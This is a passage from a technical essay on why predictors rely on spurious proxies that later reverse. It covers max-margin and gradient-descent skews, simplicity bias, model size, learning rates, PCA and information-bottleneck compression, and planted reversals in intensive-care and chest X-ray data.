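When τ² = 0.1, a fortieth of the signal's variance, most fields would consider the measurement excellent. Ten proxies still get half of the weight, and a reversal lowers R² to about zero (−0.01). With 100 proxies, their share of the weight, α, is 0.91. The source R² is then 0.798, versus 0.780 for the reading alone, and the target R² is −1.84.

These numbers resemble those for the ridge penalty, but the remedy is different. Here the proxies improve the source predictions because they average out the error in the reading. This predictor is the best possible in the source domain, so neither more data nor a better training algorithm will lower α. Better measurement will lower it, but the more proxies there are, the more precise the measurement must be. With 100 proxies, τ² must be below 0.01 for the drivers to get most of the weight.

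Colored MNIST has a related problem, because shape is an imperfect guide to the label and colour helps predict the label in cases where shape is misleading. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) note that many theoretical explanations of reliance on proxies depend on imperfect features of this kind. They consider this insufficient, because networks use the background to classify cows and camels even though an animal's shape is enough to tell which it is.

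### When the stable features suffice

Nagarajan and colleagues study tasks that ought to be easy. Some features, called stable, determine the label perfectly and have the same distribution in every domain. A single proxy takes two values, such as a green or yellow background, and is independent of the stable features within each class. The learner receives the stable features and the proxy as separate inputs and has to find a linear rule.

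In the simplest such task, the label y is +1 or −1, the one stable feature equals y, and the proxy equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The natural benchmark is the max-margin classifier, the linear rule whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Equivalently, it is the rule with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label. A weight of 1 on the stable feature alone meets this requirement. Any weight on the proxy would lower the scores of the exceptions, where proxy and label disagree, so the max-margin classifier ignores the proxy even if p is 0.99.

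Image data behave differently because of what the researchers call a geometric skew. When they fitted max-margin classifiers to the stable features of MNIST digits and of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the weights had to grow with the number of training images. They do not explain this growth, but suspect that larger samples contain more rare, difficult images. Because the weights grow with the sample, separating a few exceptions takes much smaller weights than separating the whole dataset.

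A made-up example shows why this favours the proxy. Suppose that separating all the images by their stable features takes weights whose squares sum to 100, while separating only the exceptions, without misclassifying the rest, takes weights whose squares sum to 1. A weight of 1 on the proxy gives ordinary images their score of 1 but gives the exceptions −1. Doubling the weights that separate the exceptions brings their score to 2 − 1 = 1 and the sum of those squared weights to 4. With the proxy's weight included, the squares sum to 4 + 1 = 5 instead of 100, so the max-margin classifier will not rely on the stable features alone.

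The researchers' theorem turns this into bounds. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions divided by the size needed for all the data, where size means the square root of the sum of squares. In its informal version, for a proxy with values ±1, the theorem states that

1 − 2√r ≤ proxy weight ≤ 1/r − 1

In the made-up case r is 0.1, so the proxy weight is at least 0.37. As the exceptions become rarer, r approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. A reversal then subtracts about 2 from a score of about 1, so the prediction is wrong. If r is close to 1, the upper bound keeps the proxy weight close to zero.

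To test this, Nagarajan and colleagues gave MNIST digits a "background colour" and varied how strongly it matched the label in training. In the test data, the colour always indicated the wrong class. The max-margin classifier's accuracy dropped steadily as the training correlation rose, even though the digits' features were enough to separate the classes.

The same tendency toward small weights makes the number of proxies matter, even without an explicit penalty. Nagarajan and colleagues consider one stable feature that always equals the label and D independent proxies that each match the label somewhat more often than not. If D is large enough, the sum of the proxies separates all the training examples. In the max-margin classifier, the ratio of the proxies' combined weight to the stable feature's weight then grows at least in proportion to √D. If each proxy matches the label more than 75%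 of the time, this ratio is at least 2.5 for 100 proxies and 7.9 for 1,000.

### Stopping before the end

The max-margin classifier is where training on separable data would end if it went on forever. Gradient descent starts with small weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. Nagarajan and colleagues show that stopping long before that limit, as happens in practice, causes a second problem, the statistical skew, even in the simplest task above.

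At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so they influence the weights equally. Every example pushes the stable feature's weight up. A fraction p of the examples push the proxy's weight up and the rest push it down, for a net push of 2p − 1. With p = 0.9, the proxy's weight grows 0.8 times as fast as the stable feature's. The examples that push it down soon have larger losses than the others and push harder, but by then all the losses are small, so each step changes the weights only slightly.

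For a proxy with values ±1, a loss that falls exponentially with the score, and very small steps from zero weights, the equations have an exact solution. The proxy's weight levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.1 when p is 0.9, while the stable feature's weight keeps growing with the logarithm of training time. The ratio of the proxy's weight to the stable feature's is therefore slow to fall, from 0.17 at time 1,000 to 0.08 at time 1,000,000. The researchers prove the same logarithmic rate for their whole class of easy tasks, as long as there is no geometric skew, and the decline takes longer when the training correlation is stronger.

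In the simplest task, a ratio below 1 means that a reversal makes predictions less confident but not wrong. Errors appear only with harder examples or a proxy with larger values. Experiments with neural networks tested the effect of larger proxy values. The researchers made two copies of a set of images, one with the proxy matching the label and one with it mismatched. Across both copies together, the proxy didn't help predict the label. They then duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplicates leave the geometry of the data unchanged, so any new reliance on the proxy must come from the frequencies. When the researchers changed the proxy's correlation and scale at test time, networks trained on the unbalanced set lost more accuracy than those trained on the balanced set, on both MNIST digits and CIFAR-10.

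In the easy tasks, linear rules do not rely on the proxy if both skews are absent. In other tasks, other mechanisms can make a rule rely on a proxy, and some proxies are hard to recognise. In one of the paper's examples, most training pictures of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, but the tint was not linked to the animal. A network's accuracy still fell by at least about 20% when all the test pictures were green. The researchers traced this to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels.

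### Preference for simple features

In these easy tasks, a straight-line rule works for the stable features. Stable features often require a more complicated rule than the proxy does, and this difference in complexity has a separate effect. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a rule needs to predict the label from it as well as possible. One threshold is enough for the paper's simplest feature, but for others, positive and negative examples alternate in five or seven bands, so the rule has to change its answer four or six times.

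In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one threshold feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled feature values among the examples. Shuffling all 49 five-band features had no effect on the predicted classes, while shuffling the threshold feature reduced performance to chance. The result was the same with 249 five-band features. When the data had no threshold feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the five-band features and reached 100% accuracy.

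More surprisingly, the networks relied on the simple threshold feature even when added noise made it predict the label only 95% of the time, while each seven-band feature was still perfect. Their test accuracy was about 95%, and shuffling the threshold feature reduced it to 50%. Networks trained without that feature scored 100%. So the preference for simple features lowered accuracy in the source domain too, which neither imperfect measurement nor a well-tuned ridge penalty would do.

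The pattern also held for images. Each picture combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck, and four standard image networks used only the digit. One of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only useful cue.

One simple feature outweighed 249 complicated ones, so having many inputs is not an advantage in itself. The proxies in the running example benefit from their number because a plain average of them recovers the signal. If each proxy needed its own complicated rule, adding more might make no difference. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between simple and spurious features is a hypothesis. When a cause is simple and a proxy is complicated, a preference for simple features would protect against relying on the proxy.

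Later work supports the basic finding and adds conditions. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a small network whose label depends on whether two inputs differ, a rule that no single threshold can express. A third input usually matches the label. They prove that the network learns this shortcut first and exponentially fast, and that the shortcut then suppresses learning of the correct rule. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions, even with enough data to learn the rule had there been no shortcut. If the shortcut's correlation with the label fully reversed, every example would be an exception and the network would almost always be wrong. When exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, however, preliminary evidence suggests that the network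 eventually learns the correct rule in a separate group of units, without forgetting the shortcut.

Experiments on images in which texture matters most support the same conclusion. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks learn a few coarse patterns in preference to many fine ones, although the fine ones predict the label better.

How much data the learner has also matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule's total cost is the number of bits needed to describe the rule itself, plus N times the extra bits per example caused by its imperfect predictions, where N is the number of examples. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are three rules:

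| Rule | Bits for the rule | Extra bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple proxy | 100 | 0.5 |
| Stable features | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Stable features plus complicated clues to the domain | 10,000 | 0 |

The simple proxy gives the shortest combined description of the rule and the labels up to 2,250 examples, the stable features do from there to 90,000, and the most complicated rule does beyond that. More data therefore first removes a crude shortcut and may later introduce a subtle one that can fail in a new domain. Marty and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored MNIST with added domain-specific watermarks, and networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. The theory does not cover compressing the inputs into a small representation.

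This qualifies Shah and colleagues' result but does not overturn it. Their networks had enough data to learn the banded features alone, but still used the noisy simple feature. If the compression account is right, a much larger sample might have changed that.

### Large models and memorised exceptions

Making a network larger can worsen these problems, even though a larger network has room for both the simple rule and the complicated one. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that overparameterised models, which have more than enough parameters to fit every training example, had lower average errors but higher errors on exceptions to the spurious correlation.

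The researchers used two image datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and both kinds mostly appear on matching backgrounds. The researchers divided each dataset into four groups by label and proxy, gave every group the same total weight in training, and recorded the error in the worst group. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit all the training data had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had an error of 26.6%, and the models that fitted all the training data had errors of at least 42.4%. Without the reweighting, the worst-group error was high at every size.

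One explanation is memorisation. A large model can fit any single example through incidental details that occur nowhere else, without affecting other predictions. But each memorised example makes the weights larger, and training favours small weights, so the model tends towards the rule that leaves fewer examples to memorise. In one simulation, there are 3,000 training examples, of which 10% are exceptions, and the stable features are much noisier than the proxies. These settings imply that the best rule using only the stable features misclassifies about 16% of the examples, or 480, while a rule using only the proxies misclassifies only the 300 exceptions. Large models had a worst-group error of about 55% in this simulation, compared with 28.5% for the best small model.

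Several checks support this account. When the researchers replaced the proxies with pure noise, or made exceptions as common as ordinary examples, larger models did better in the worst group too. Discarding ordinary examples until all groups were the same size also helped, because it left fewer examples that a model using the stable rule would have to memorise. On CelebA, a large network trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1%, despite using only 3.4% of the data. By contrast, Qiao and Low (2024) prove in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that label errors make it easier for the proxy rule to end up with the smaller weights.

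Bombari and Mondelli link size and reliance differently. They study a model that passes the inputs through a very large number of fixed random units and trains only the final weights. Even without a penalty, its predictions match those of a linear regression with a ridge penalty. The strength of this hidden penalty depends on the shape of the units' response. The model relied on the spurious part with one common choice of response, where the penalty was about 0.05, but this reliance almost disappeared with a nearly linear response, where the penalty was about 0.005.

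In the running example a penalty increases reliance on proxies, but Sagawa and colleagues report that a stronger penalty improved the worst-group error of large models. The results probably differ because the penalty limits memorising only in their experiments. There, the exceptions carry extra weight in training, and a large model can fit them by memorising. A strong penalty makes memorising harder, so the model does better by learning a rule that works for the exceptions. The regression in the running example has no spare parameters for memorising and no exceptions with extra weight, so the penalty only affects how coefficient weight is divided between drivers and proxies. Neither case shows that penalties are harmful or helpful in general.

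### The size of the training steps

Many of these results describe "standard" training, but that involves choices, including the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that this choice can matter a great deal. They trained networks at many learning rates, up to the point where training broke down. Higher rates generally gave better results on data in which the proxy no longer predicted the label.

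| Dataset and network | Lowest test accuracy | Highest test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, simple fully connected network | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Digits combined with photographs, ResNet18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Digits combined with photographs, fully connected network | 35.2% | 35.4% |

ResNet18 and ResNet50 are image networks with 18 and 50 layers. In this ten-class Colored MNIST, colour matches the digit in 97.5% of the training images.

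The proposed mechanism starts from the same early phase as the other accounts, in which the network has learned the proxy and gets the exceptions wrong. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident, even when it is wrong. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so it is very large for confident mistakes. In a two-class task where 2.5% of the examples are exceptions, they account for about 4% of the total loss if the network gives its preferred label a probability of 0.6, and more than 99% if it gives that label 0.999. The next steps then depend almost entirely on the exceptions and push the network away from the proxy. In effect, training reweights the data without anyone having to identify the exceptions. The peak share of the loss from exceptions during training correlated strongly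 with final test accuracy.

This complicates the account of model size. The ResNets did worse than the simple network on Colored MNIST at unfavourable learning rates, but much better at favourable ones. The networks differ in design as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, but a large model evidently does not have to rely on the proxy. A penalty on squared weights can also help. Varying it moved a ResNet18's accuracy on Colored MNIST between 71.7% and 89.7%, and combining such a penalty with a high learning rate raised the accuracy to 94.3%.

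The mechanism also needs exceptions in the training data. In the pictures that Shah and colleagues made from digits and vehicles, the two parts always agreed, so a network that used only the digit never made a confident mistake. Barsbey and colleagues used a ten-class version of that dataset in which 10% of the training pictures were exceptions. The lack of confident mistakes may also explain why Shah and colleagues found no benefit from tuning the learning rate in their experiment with a 95% accurate feature. That feature was wrong only for examples close to its threshold, where a network is unlikely to be confident.

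## What compression keeps and what it discards

Analysts with many inputs often compress them into a short summary and predict the outcome from that. A ridge penalty favours proxies because it is small when weight is spread over many of them. Compression can favour proxies too, depending on whether the method uses the outcome to build the summary.

### Compression that ignores the outcome

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses only the inputs. It finds the weighted sum of the inputs that has the largest variance among all sums whose squared weights add to 1. This is called the leading component. Each later component has the largest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier components. The analyst keeps the first few components and drops the rest.

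The running example shows what this does to a block of proxies. The figures are calculated from that example, not taken from published results, and assume unlimited data, four drivers with a weight of 1 each, and ten proxies. Because the drivers are independent, any weighted sum of them has variance 1 if the squared weights add up to 1. The proxies all contain G, so if each gets a weight of 1/√10, their sum contains √10 · G, which has variance 10 × 4 = 40. The noise adds 1, for a total variance of 41, compared with 1 for the drivers.

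Proxies account for 97.7% of the leading component's squared weights. The component's variance is 42.0, out of a total of 54 for all 14 inputs. A regression of the outcome on this component alone predicts 0.98G plus a little noise in the source domain, with an R² of 0.78. In the target domain, the same regression predicts −0.93G plus noise, with an R² of −2.20.

| Number of proxies m | Proxies' share of squared weights | Source R² | Target R² after full reversal |
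|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 0.68 | −1.25 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.78 | −2.20 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 0.80 | −2.38 |

Even a single proxy dominates, partly because its variance is 5 and a driver's is 1. Rescaling every input to variance 1 removes that difference but doesn't change the number of proxies. With ten proxies, the target R² after rescaling is −1.71.

Keeping more components hardly helps until the last one is included. Twelve of the other 13 have variance 1 and contain only noise in individual proxies and differences between drivers that cancel out of G, so they carry no information about the outcome. The last component, with variance 0.024, holds the remaining information because it measures the small difference between the values of G implied by the drivers and by the proxies. A regression on the first 13 components still has a target R² of −2.20. Adding the 14th raises it to 0.80, because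 the regression can then separate drivers from proxies and give the proxies no weight.

Discarding the low-variance component also hides the reversal. That component's variance is 3.84 in the target domain, about 160 times as large as in the source, while the leading component's variance only falls from 42.0 to 38.2. An analyst who monitors the one-number summary would see only a slight change in spread.

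PCA favors variation that many inputs share, whether or not those inputs are causal. If a hospital recorded ten laboratory values that all reflect illness and only one measure of note length, the leading component would consist mostly of laboratory values, and a reversal in note length's correlation with the outcome would do much less damage.

### Compression guided by the outcome

In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed using the outcome to decide what a summary should keep. Their example is a transcript of speech, which contains far less information than the sound wave but keeps all the words. Identifying the speaker would require a different summary of the recording.

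The method measures both size and usefulness by mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. It is zero when A and B are independent. With X for the inputs, U for the summary and T for the outcome, the information bottleneck chooses the summary that minimises

I(X; U) − β · I(U; T)

The first term penalizes information the summary keeps about the inputs, and the second rewards information about the outcome. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At β = 0 the best summary is a constant, and as β grows the summary can become arbitrarily detailed. Tishby and colleagues assume that the joint distribution of inputs and outcome is known, and leave aside estimating it from a sample.

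Finding the best summary is hard in general, but Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved the case in which inputs and outcomes are jointly normal. The best summary consists of weighted sums of the inputs plus independent noise. The weights come from canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the inputs and the weighted sum of the outcomes that correlate most strongly, then a second such pair, and so on. Each sum of the inputs enters the summary only when β exceeds 1/r², where r is its canonical correlation. In one of their examples, with two inputs and a single outcome, the threshold is 20, so the best summary is empty at β = 15 and contains one weighted sum at β = 100.

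With a single outcome, there is only one informative sum, the one most correlated with that outcome. Ordinary least squares finds the same sum, because the best linear prediction from any weighted sum has a mean squared error of (1 − r²) times the outcome's variance, which is lowest when r² is highest. Here r is the sum's correlation with the outcome. The Gaussian bottleneck for one outcome is therefore ordinary least squares with noise added to the fitted value, up to a scaling factor.

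In the running example, least squares with unlimited data gives the proxies no weight, so the bottleneck gives them none either, however many there are. Tightening the bottleneck adds noise to the summary but does not move any weight from the drivers to the proxies. Since r² is 0.8, the summary is empty until β reaches 1.25. Above that, Chechik and colleagues' formulas give the following results:

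| β | Bits kept about the inputs | R² in source and target |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| no limit | no limit | 0.80 |

A two-bit summary built this way has a slightly lower R² in the source domain than the leading principal component (0.75 versus 0.78), but its R² does not drop in the target domain.

This protection works only if the drivers make the proxies redundant. If the analyst has only noisy measurements of the drivers, the bottleneck relies on the proxies as much as least squares does.

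Colored MNIST is a worse case because compression favours colour, the cue whose correlation with the label reverses under the shift. In the pooled training data, colour carries 0.39 bits about the label and shape only 0.19. Storing either one takes about one bit, so a summary with room for only one should keep colour. The bottleneck discards what is redundant for predicting the outcome in the source domain, so it can keep an unstable proxy, which is often not redundant there.

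### A puzzling experiment

Javidian tested two versions of the Gaussian bottleneck on the model that the running example comes from. One version used every input, and the other used only the Markov blanket, which here consists of the drivers. The scores below are for the target domain, after the proxies reversed.

| Inputs available | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
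| Markov blanket | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| All inputs | 7.96 | 10.03 | −15.89 |

A theorem in Javidian's paper shows that, in the Gaussian case, restricting the bottleneck's inputs to the Markov blanket loses nothing, whatever the size of the summary. With unlimited data and some noise in every proxy, the bottleneck should therefore give the proxies zero weight whether or not its inputs are restricted. The two versions would then be the same prediction rule and score the same in every domain, including one where the proxies reverse. Javidian instead explains the poor predictions by saying that the proxies dominate a tight bottleneck in the source domain and then reverse. That would describe PCA well, but it does not fit the Gaussian bottleneck. *Causal Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026), a short conference version of the paper, repeats the theorem without the experiment.

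The size of the failure is also puzzling. The following calculation is not in the paper but applies the running example's formulas to its published scores. If the version with all inputs relied entirely on proxies, a full reversal would give an R² of −3 × 0.82 = −2.46. The scores imply an outcome variance of about 6, so the root mean squared error would be about 4.5. The reported error is 10.03, which makes the mean squared error almost five times as large as complete reliance on reversed proxies can explain.

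A score of −15.89 implies α = 2.26 under the earlier formula, target R² = ρ(1 − 4α²). The proxies would then carry 2.26 times the weight needed to predict G, and the drivers −1.26 times. These add up to 1 in the source domain, so the predictions look fine there. In the target domain the proxies' contribution changes sign, and the prediction becomes −3.5G. The paper's scatter plots look consistent with this, since their axes extend to about ±20 for these predictions and about ±5 for the true outcomes.

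Sampling error can produce such weights. In the source domain, the drivers and the average proxy contain almost the same signal, so a finite sample says little about how to divide the weight between them. For least squares without an intercept, the expected increase in mean squared error caused by estimating the weights from n examples is

source: (k + m) / (n − k − m − 1)

target: (k + m(4V/s² + 1)) / (n − k − m − 1)

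where s² is the variance of the noise in each proxy. The term 4V/s² appears because the proxies in the target domain differ from their expected source values by twice the signal, and the less noise they contained in the source, the less the data limited the weight on that difference. Here are three cases with four drivers, 100 proxies and V = 4:

| Proxy noise variance s² | Examples n | Source R² on new data | Target R² |
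|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 125 | −0.24 | −16.2 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.79 | −16.1 |

The settings in the last two rows were chosen to match the published score. When s² is 1, a failure this large occurs only if there are barely more examples than inputs, and the predictor would also fail on new source data. When the proxies are nearly noise-free, the same failure can occur with 2,000 examples and an almost perfect source score. Javidian does not state the number of variables, the sample size or the proxies' noise variance for this experiment, so the scores alone are not enough to determine which case applies, if either does.

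Sampling error is also an imperfect explanation, because it is as likely to make α negative as positive. A negative α would make the target predictions far too large but leave their sign correct, whereas Javidian describes the summary as anti-predictive. Repeating the experiment with new random samples would help test this explanation. If the correlation between predictions and outcomes is negative in about half of the runs, sampling error is probably responsible, but if it is negative in nearly all of them, something else is increasing the weight on the proxies.

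One candidate explanation is whitening, which rescales the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Whitening divides by the standard deviation in each direction, so small errors in the smallest variances have large effects. In the running example with 100 proxies, the variances range from 402 down to 0.0025. Programmers often add a small constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable, and this acts as a ridge penalty, which moves weight to the proxies. With unlimited data, however, a ridge penalty cannot raise α above 1, so it could explain a consistent reversal but not a score of −15.89. The ridge penalty and the errors in the small variances might together explain both.

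If the irrelevant nuisance variables in Javidian's model got some weight by chance, the shift in their means would add a constant to every prediction. This is unlikely to be the main cause of the error beyond a full reversal, because the reported ratio of mean absolute error to root mean squared error is 0.79. Normally distributed errors centred on zero would give a ratio of 0.80, while a constant offset large enough to explain all the error beyond a full reversal would give about 0.90.

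The experiment supports the result for the Markov blanket. The R² of 0.82 and typical error of about 1 match what we would expect from a predictor that has learned G and misses only the noise in the outcome. The experiment is much weaker evidence that an outcome-guided bottleneck prefers proxies. It also doesn't show that compression protected the other version, because that version is essentially a linear regression on the drivers.

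Javidian's test on a simulated gene network with 64 variables raises the same question. After large shifts in three of the variables, the blanket-restricted Gaussian bottleneck had an R² of 0.567 for the hidden trait, compared with 0.121 for a neural-network version of the bottleneck and −1.77 for a plain neural network. The simulated relations are linear, which gave the linear method an advantage. The test didn't include a linear regression on all the variables, which would have helped separate the effect of the choice of inputs from that of compression.

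### Adding domains to the objective

Since the ordinary bottleneck sees only one joint distribution, it has no way to tell a stable relation from an unstable one. Li, Shen and colleagues, in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, give it several labelled source domains. With D for the domain, their method maximises

I(U; T) − λ · I(T; D | U) − β · I(X; U)

The new middle term is the information the domain adds about the outcome once the summary is known. It is zero if each summary value implies the same outcome probabilities in every domain. To estimate it, the researchers train two predictors on the summary, give one of them the domain's identity as well, and compare their losses. If the predictor given the domain has the lower loss, the summary's relationship to the outcome is unstable across domains. A larger β means more compression in this objective, but less in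 the original.

The method assumes that the inputs contain causal features whose relation to the label is the same in all domains, and that the source domains differ enough to expose the unstable features. With too few domains, some spurious features may look stable by coincidence. The compression term is meant to remove them, because a summary with only causal features should contain less information about the inputs than one that also includes spurious features.

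Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that compression is needed in common classification tasks where the causal features contain all the information about the label. Methods that only require a stable relation between summary and label fail in these tasks. If the label is an exact function of an animal's shape, for example, a summary with both shape and background determines the label in every domain. It meets the stability requirement as well as shape alone does, so the final classifier can still use the background. Penalising the size of the summary favours the version without the background. Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining this penalty with the stability requirement gives the best possible predictions in new domains, even if the spurious features change, provided the causal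 features take the same range of values there as in training.

Li and colleagues compared several methods on a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, which fits this description fairly well because a digit's shape nearly always reveals its class. Colour matches the digit in every image in one training domain and in at least 90% of images in the other, and is random in the test domain. In the table, "invariance" means a penalty on relations that differ between source domains.

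| Method | Added penalties | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 11.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | invariance | 58.0% |
| Ahuja and colleagues, simpler version | compression | 58.5% |
| Ahuja and colleagues, full version | both | 71.8% |
| Li and colleagues | both | 74.2% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so ERM learned almost nothing but colour. Compression alone helped as much as invariance alone, and the two together helped more. The gap between the last two rows is smaller than the ±4.8 points that Li and colleagues report for their own method. They also tested two versions of their method, each with one penalty removed, but these results are doubtful because the same test accuracies, 69.52% and 66.93%, appear in a separate experiment on photographs, which suggests a copying error.

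In this test the colour signal vanished but did not reverse. It does reverse in the original two-class Colored MNIST, where the method did poorly. Its accuracy there, averaged over tests that each held out a different domain, was 39.9%, compared with 36.7% for ERM and 50% for random guessing. One likely reason is that shape does not fully determine the label in this dataset, so colour improves prediction enough to justify the bits needed to encode it. Across seven datasets, including this one, the method averaged 64.9%, against 63.2% for ERM and 64.0% for the best of the other methods.

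### Compressing for control

*The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2025) modifies the ordinary bottleneck so that the summary keeps causal control over the outcome, meaning how much the outcome would change if the variables were set from outside. The motive is that a summary from the ordinary bottleneck cannot support causal reasoning about the system, as explained in an earlier version, *Optimal Causal Representations and the Causal Information Bottleneck* (2024). The ordinary bottleneck may keep an input that is linked to the outcome only by a common cause, even though changing that input would not affect the outcome.

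The causal version needs a way to work out the effect of an intervention, which a table of observations alone does not provide. One way is to compare cases with the same values of the common causes and then average over those values. This requires measurements of suitable variables and enough causal knowledge to choose them, though Javidian notes that it may not require the full causal graph. The resulting summaries can be interpreted causally and used to reason about interventions.

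In the running example, a summary built for control would leave out the proxies even if the drivers were measured with error, because lengthening the ward notes does not lengthen anyone's stay. But control is a different aim from prediction, and such a summary would also discard a thermometer's reading, however well it predicts the temperature.

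## Reversals in medical, image and text data

Researchers have shown many times that reversing a correlation can ruin a predictor that relies on it, but they usually reversed the correlation themselves. When a predictor is applied to data from another hospital, camera or year, it tends to lose accuracy without doing worse than random guessing, and it is often unclear whether any single correlation changed sign.

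### Planted reversals in intensive-care records

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using data from their first 48 hours there. The dataset covers 30,680 patients across the United States, about 11% of whom died. They trained neural networks on patients from the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested them on patients from the South.

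The score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means the predictions rank such pairs wrongly more often than correctly.

On the original data, moving to the South did not hurt ERM, which scored 0.879 there, compared with 0.852 for a network trained on southern patients. The researchers then planted correlations in three ways. They added a yes-or-no flag that agreed with the outcome at a chosen rate, shifted the recorded admission weight up for patients who died and down for survivors, or discarded patients until death was far more common among men than among women. Each correlation had the opposite sign in the South.

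| Planted correlation | Training regions | South | AUROC of ERM in the South |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.879 |
| Flag agrees with the outcome | 80–100% | 10% | 0.305 |
| Flag agrees with the outcome | 60–80% | 10% | 0.694 |
| Flag agrees with the outcome | 40–60% | 10% | 0.865 |
| Recorded weight of patients who died | shifted up | shifted down | 0.209 |
| Death rates of men and women, sex not an input | 60–80% and 5–15% | 10% and 50% | 0.766 |
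| Death rates of men and women, sex an input | 60–80% and 5–15% | 10% and 50% | 0.652 |

Only the strongest planted correlations pushed the score below 0.5. The flag that agreed with the outcome in 40–60% of cases was useless on average in training, so relying on it would have done little to improve the network's predictions. Hiding the patient's sex also helped, presumably because the network then had to infer it from other measurements.

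Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate the result for the flag when they write that ERM relied completely on the planted correlation in the extreme cases. A network that ranked patients by the flag alone would score 0.10 in the South, and one that used the clinical data only to break ties would score about 0.17 (both calculated here from the flag's error rate). The actual score was 0.305, which implies that the clinical data sometimes outweighed the flag.

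With a weaker shift in recorded weight, the score rose from 0.388 to 0.556 when the training regions differed more from one another. The researchers say this is because relying on an unstable input raises the training loss more when that input behaves differently across the training data.

### Chest X-rays from another country

The same researchers also trained X-ray models on two American collections, without planting a spurious correlation, and tested them on PadChest, a Spanish collection. For pneumonia, ERM scored 0.718, compared with 0.841 for a network trained on PadChest itself. Averaged over eight diagnoses, ERM scored 0.862 and the PadChest-trained network scored 0.894. The ERM models did worse but still ranked patients much better than chance.

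One possible cause is that a network can recognise where an image comes from. In the American training data, 7.37% of the images in one collection showed pneumonia, compared with 2.45% in the other. Given these rates and the sizes of the two collections, a rule that recognised the collection and ignored the lungs would have an AUROC of 0.62 on the pooled training data. Networks plausibly pick up such cues, since Salaudeen and colleagues mention that they can predict a patient's race from chest X-rays using features that people cannot see.

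All the images in the Spanish test come from the same collection, so a cue of this kind would carry no information and the rule would score 0.5. The signal would reverse only if the target domain included at least two sites, and the site whose images resembled those of the high-pneumonia collection had less pneumonia than the other.

Differences in labelling could also explain part of the loss. The slides for *On the limits of cross-domain* (2020) give results for a model trained on X-rays from Maryland and tested on PadChest:

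| Finding | AUROC in Maryland | AUROC in Spain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.73 | 0.83 | +0.10 |
| Consolidation | 0.82 | 0.91 | +0.09 |
| Mass | 0.88 | 0.89 | +0.01 |
| Nodule | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| Infiltration | 0.73 | 0.60 | −0.13 |

The model did better abroad on pneumonia and consolidation, and worse on nodules and infiltration. The slides describe these results as strange and mention disagreement about the labels. If two hospitals use "infiltration" to mean different things, the outcome has changed, and even a predictor that used only causes would do worse.

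Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to use chest tubes as a proxy for collapsed lungs in medical images. Doctors insert these tubes after diagnosis, so untreated patients don't have them, and the model may miss the people who most need a diagnosis. The correlation would reverse only if tubes were more common among patients without a collapsed lung, for instance in a ward where most patients with tubes have already recovered.

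### Birds and dogs on unusual backgrounds

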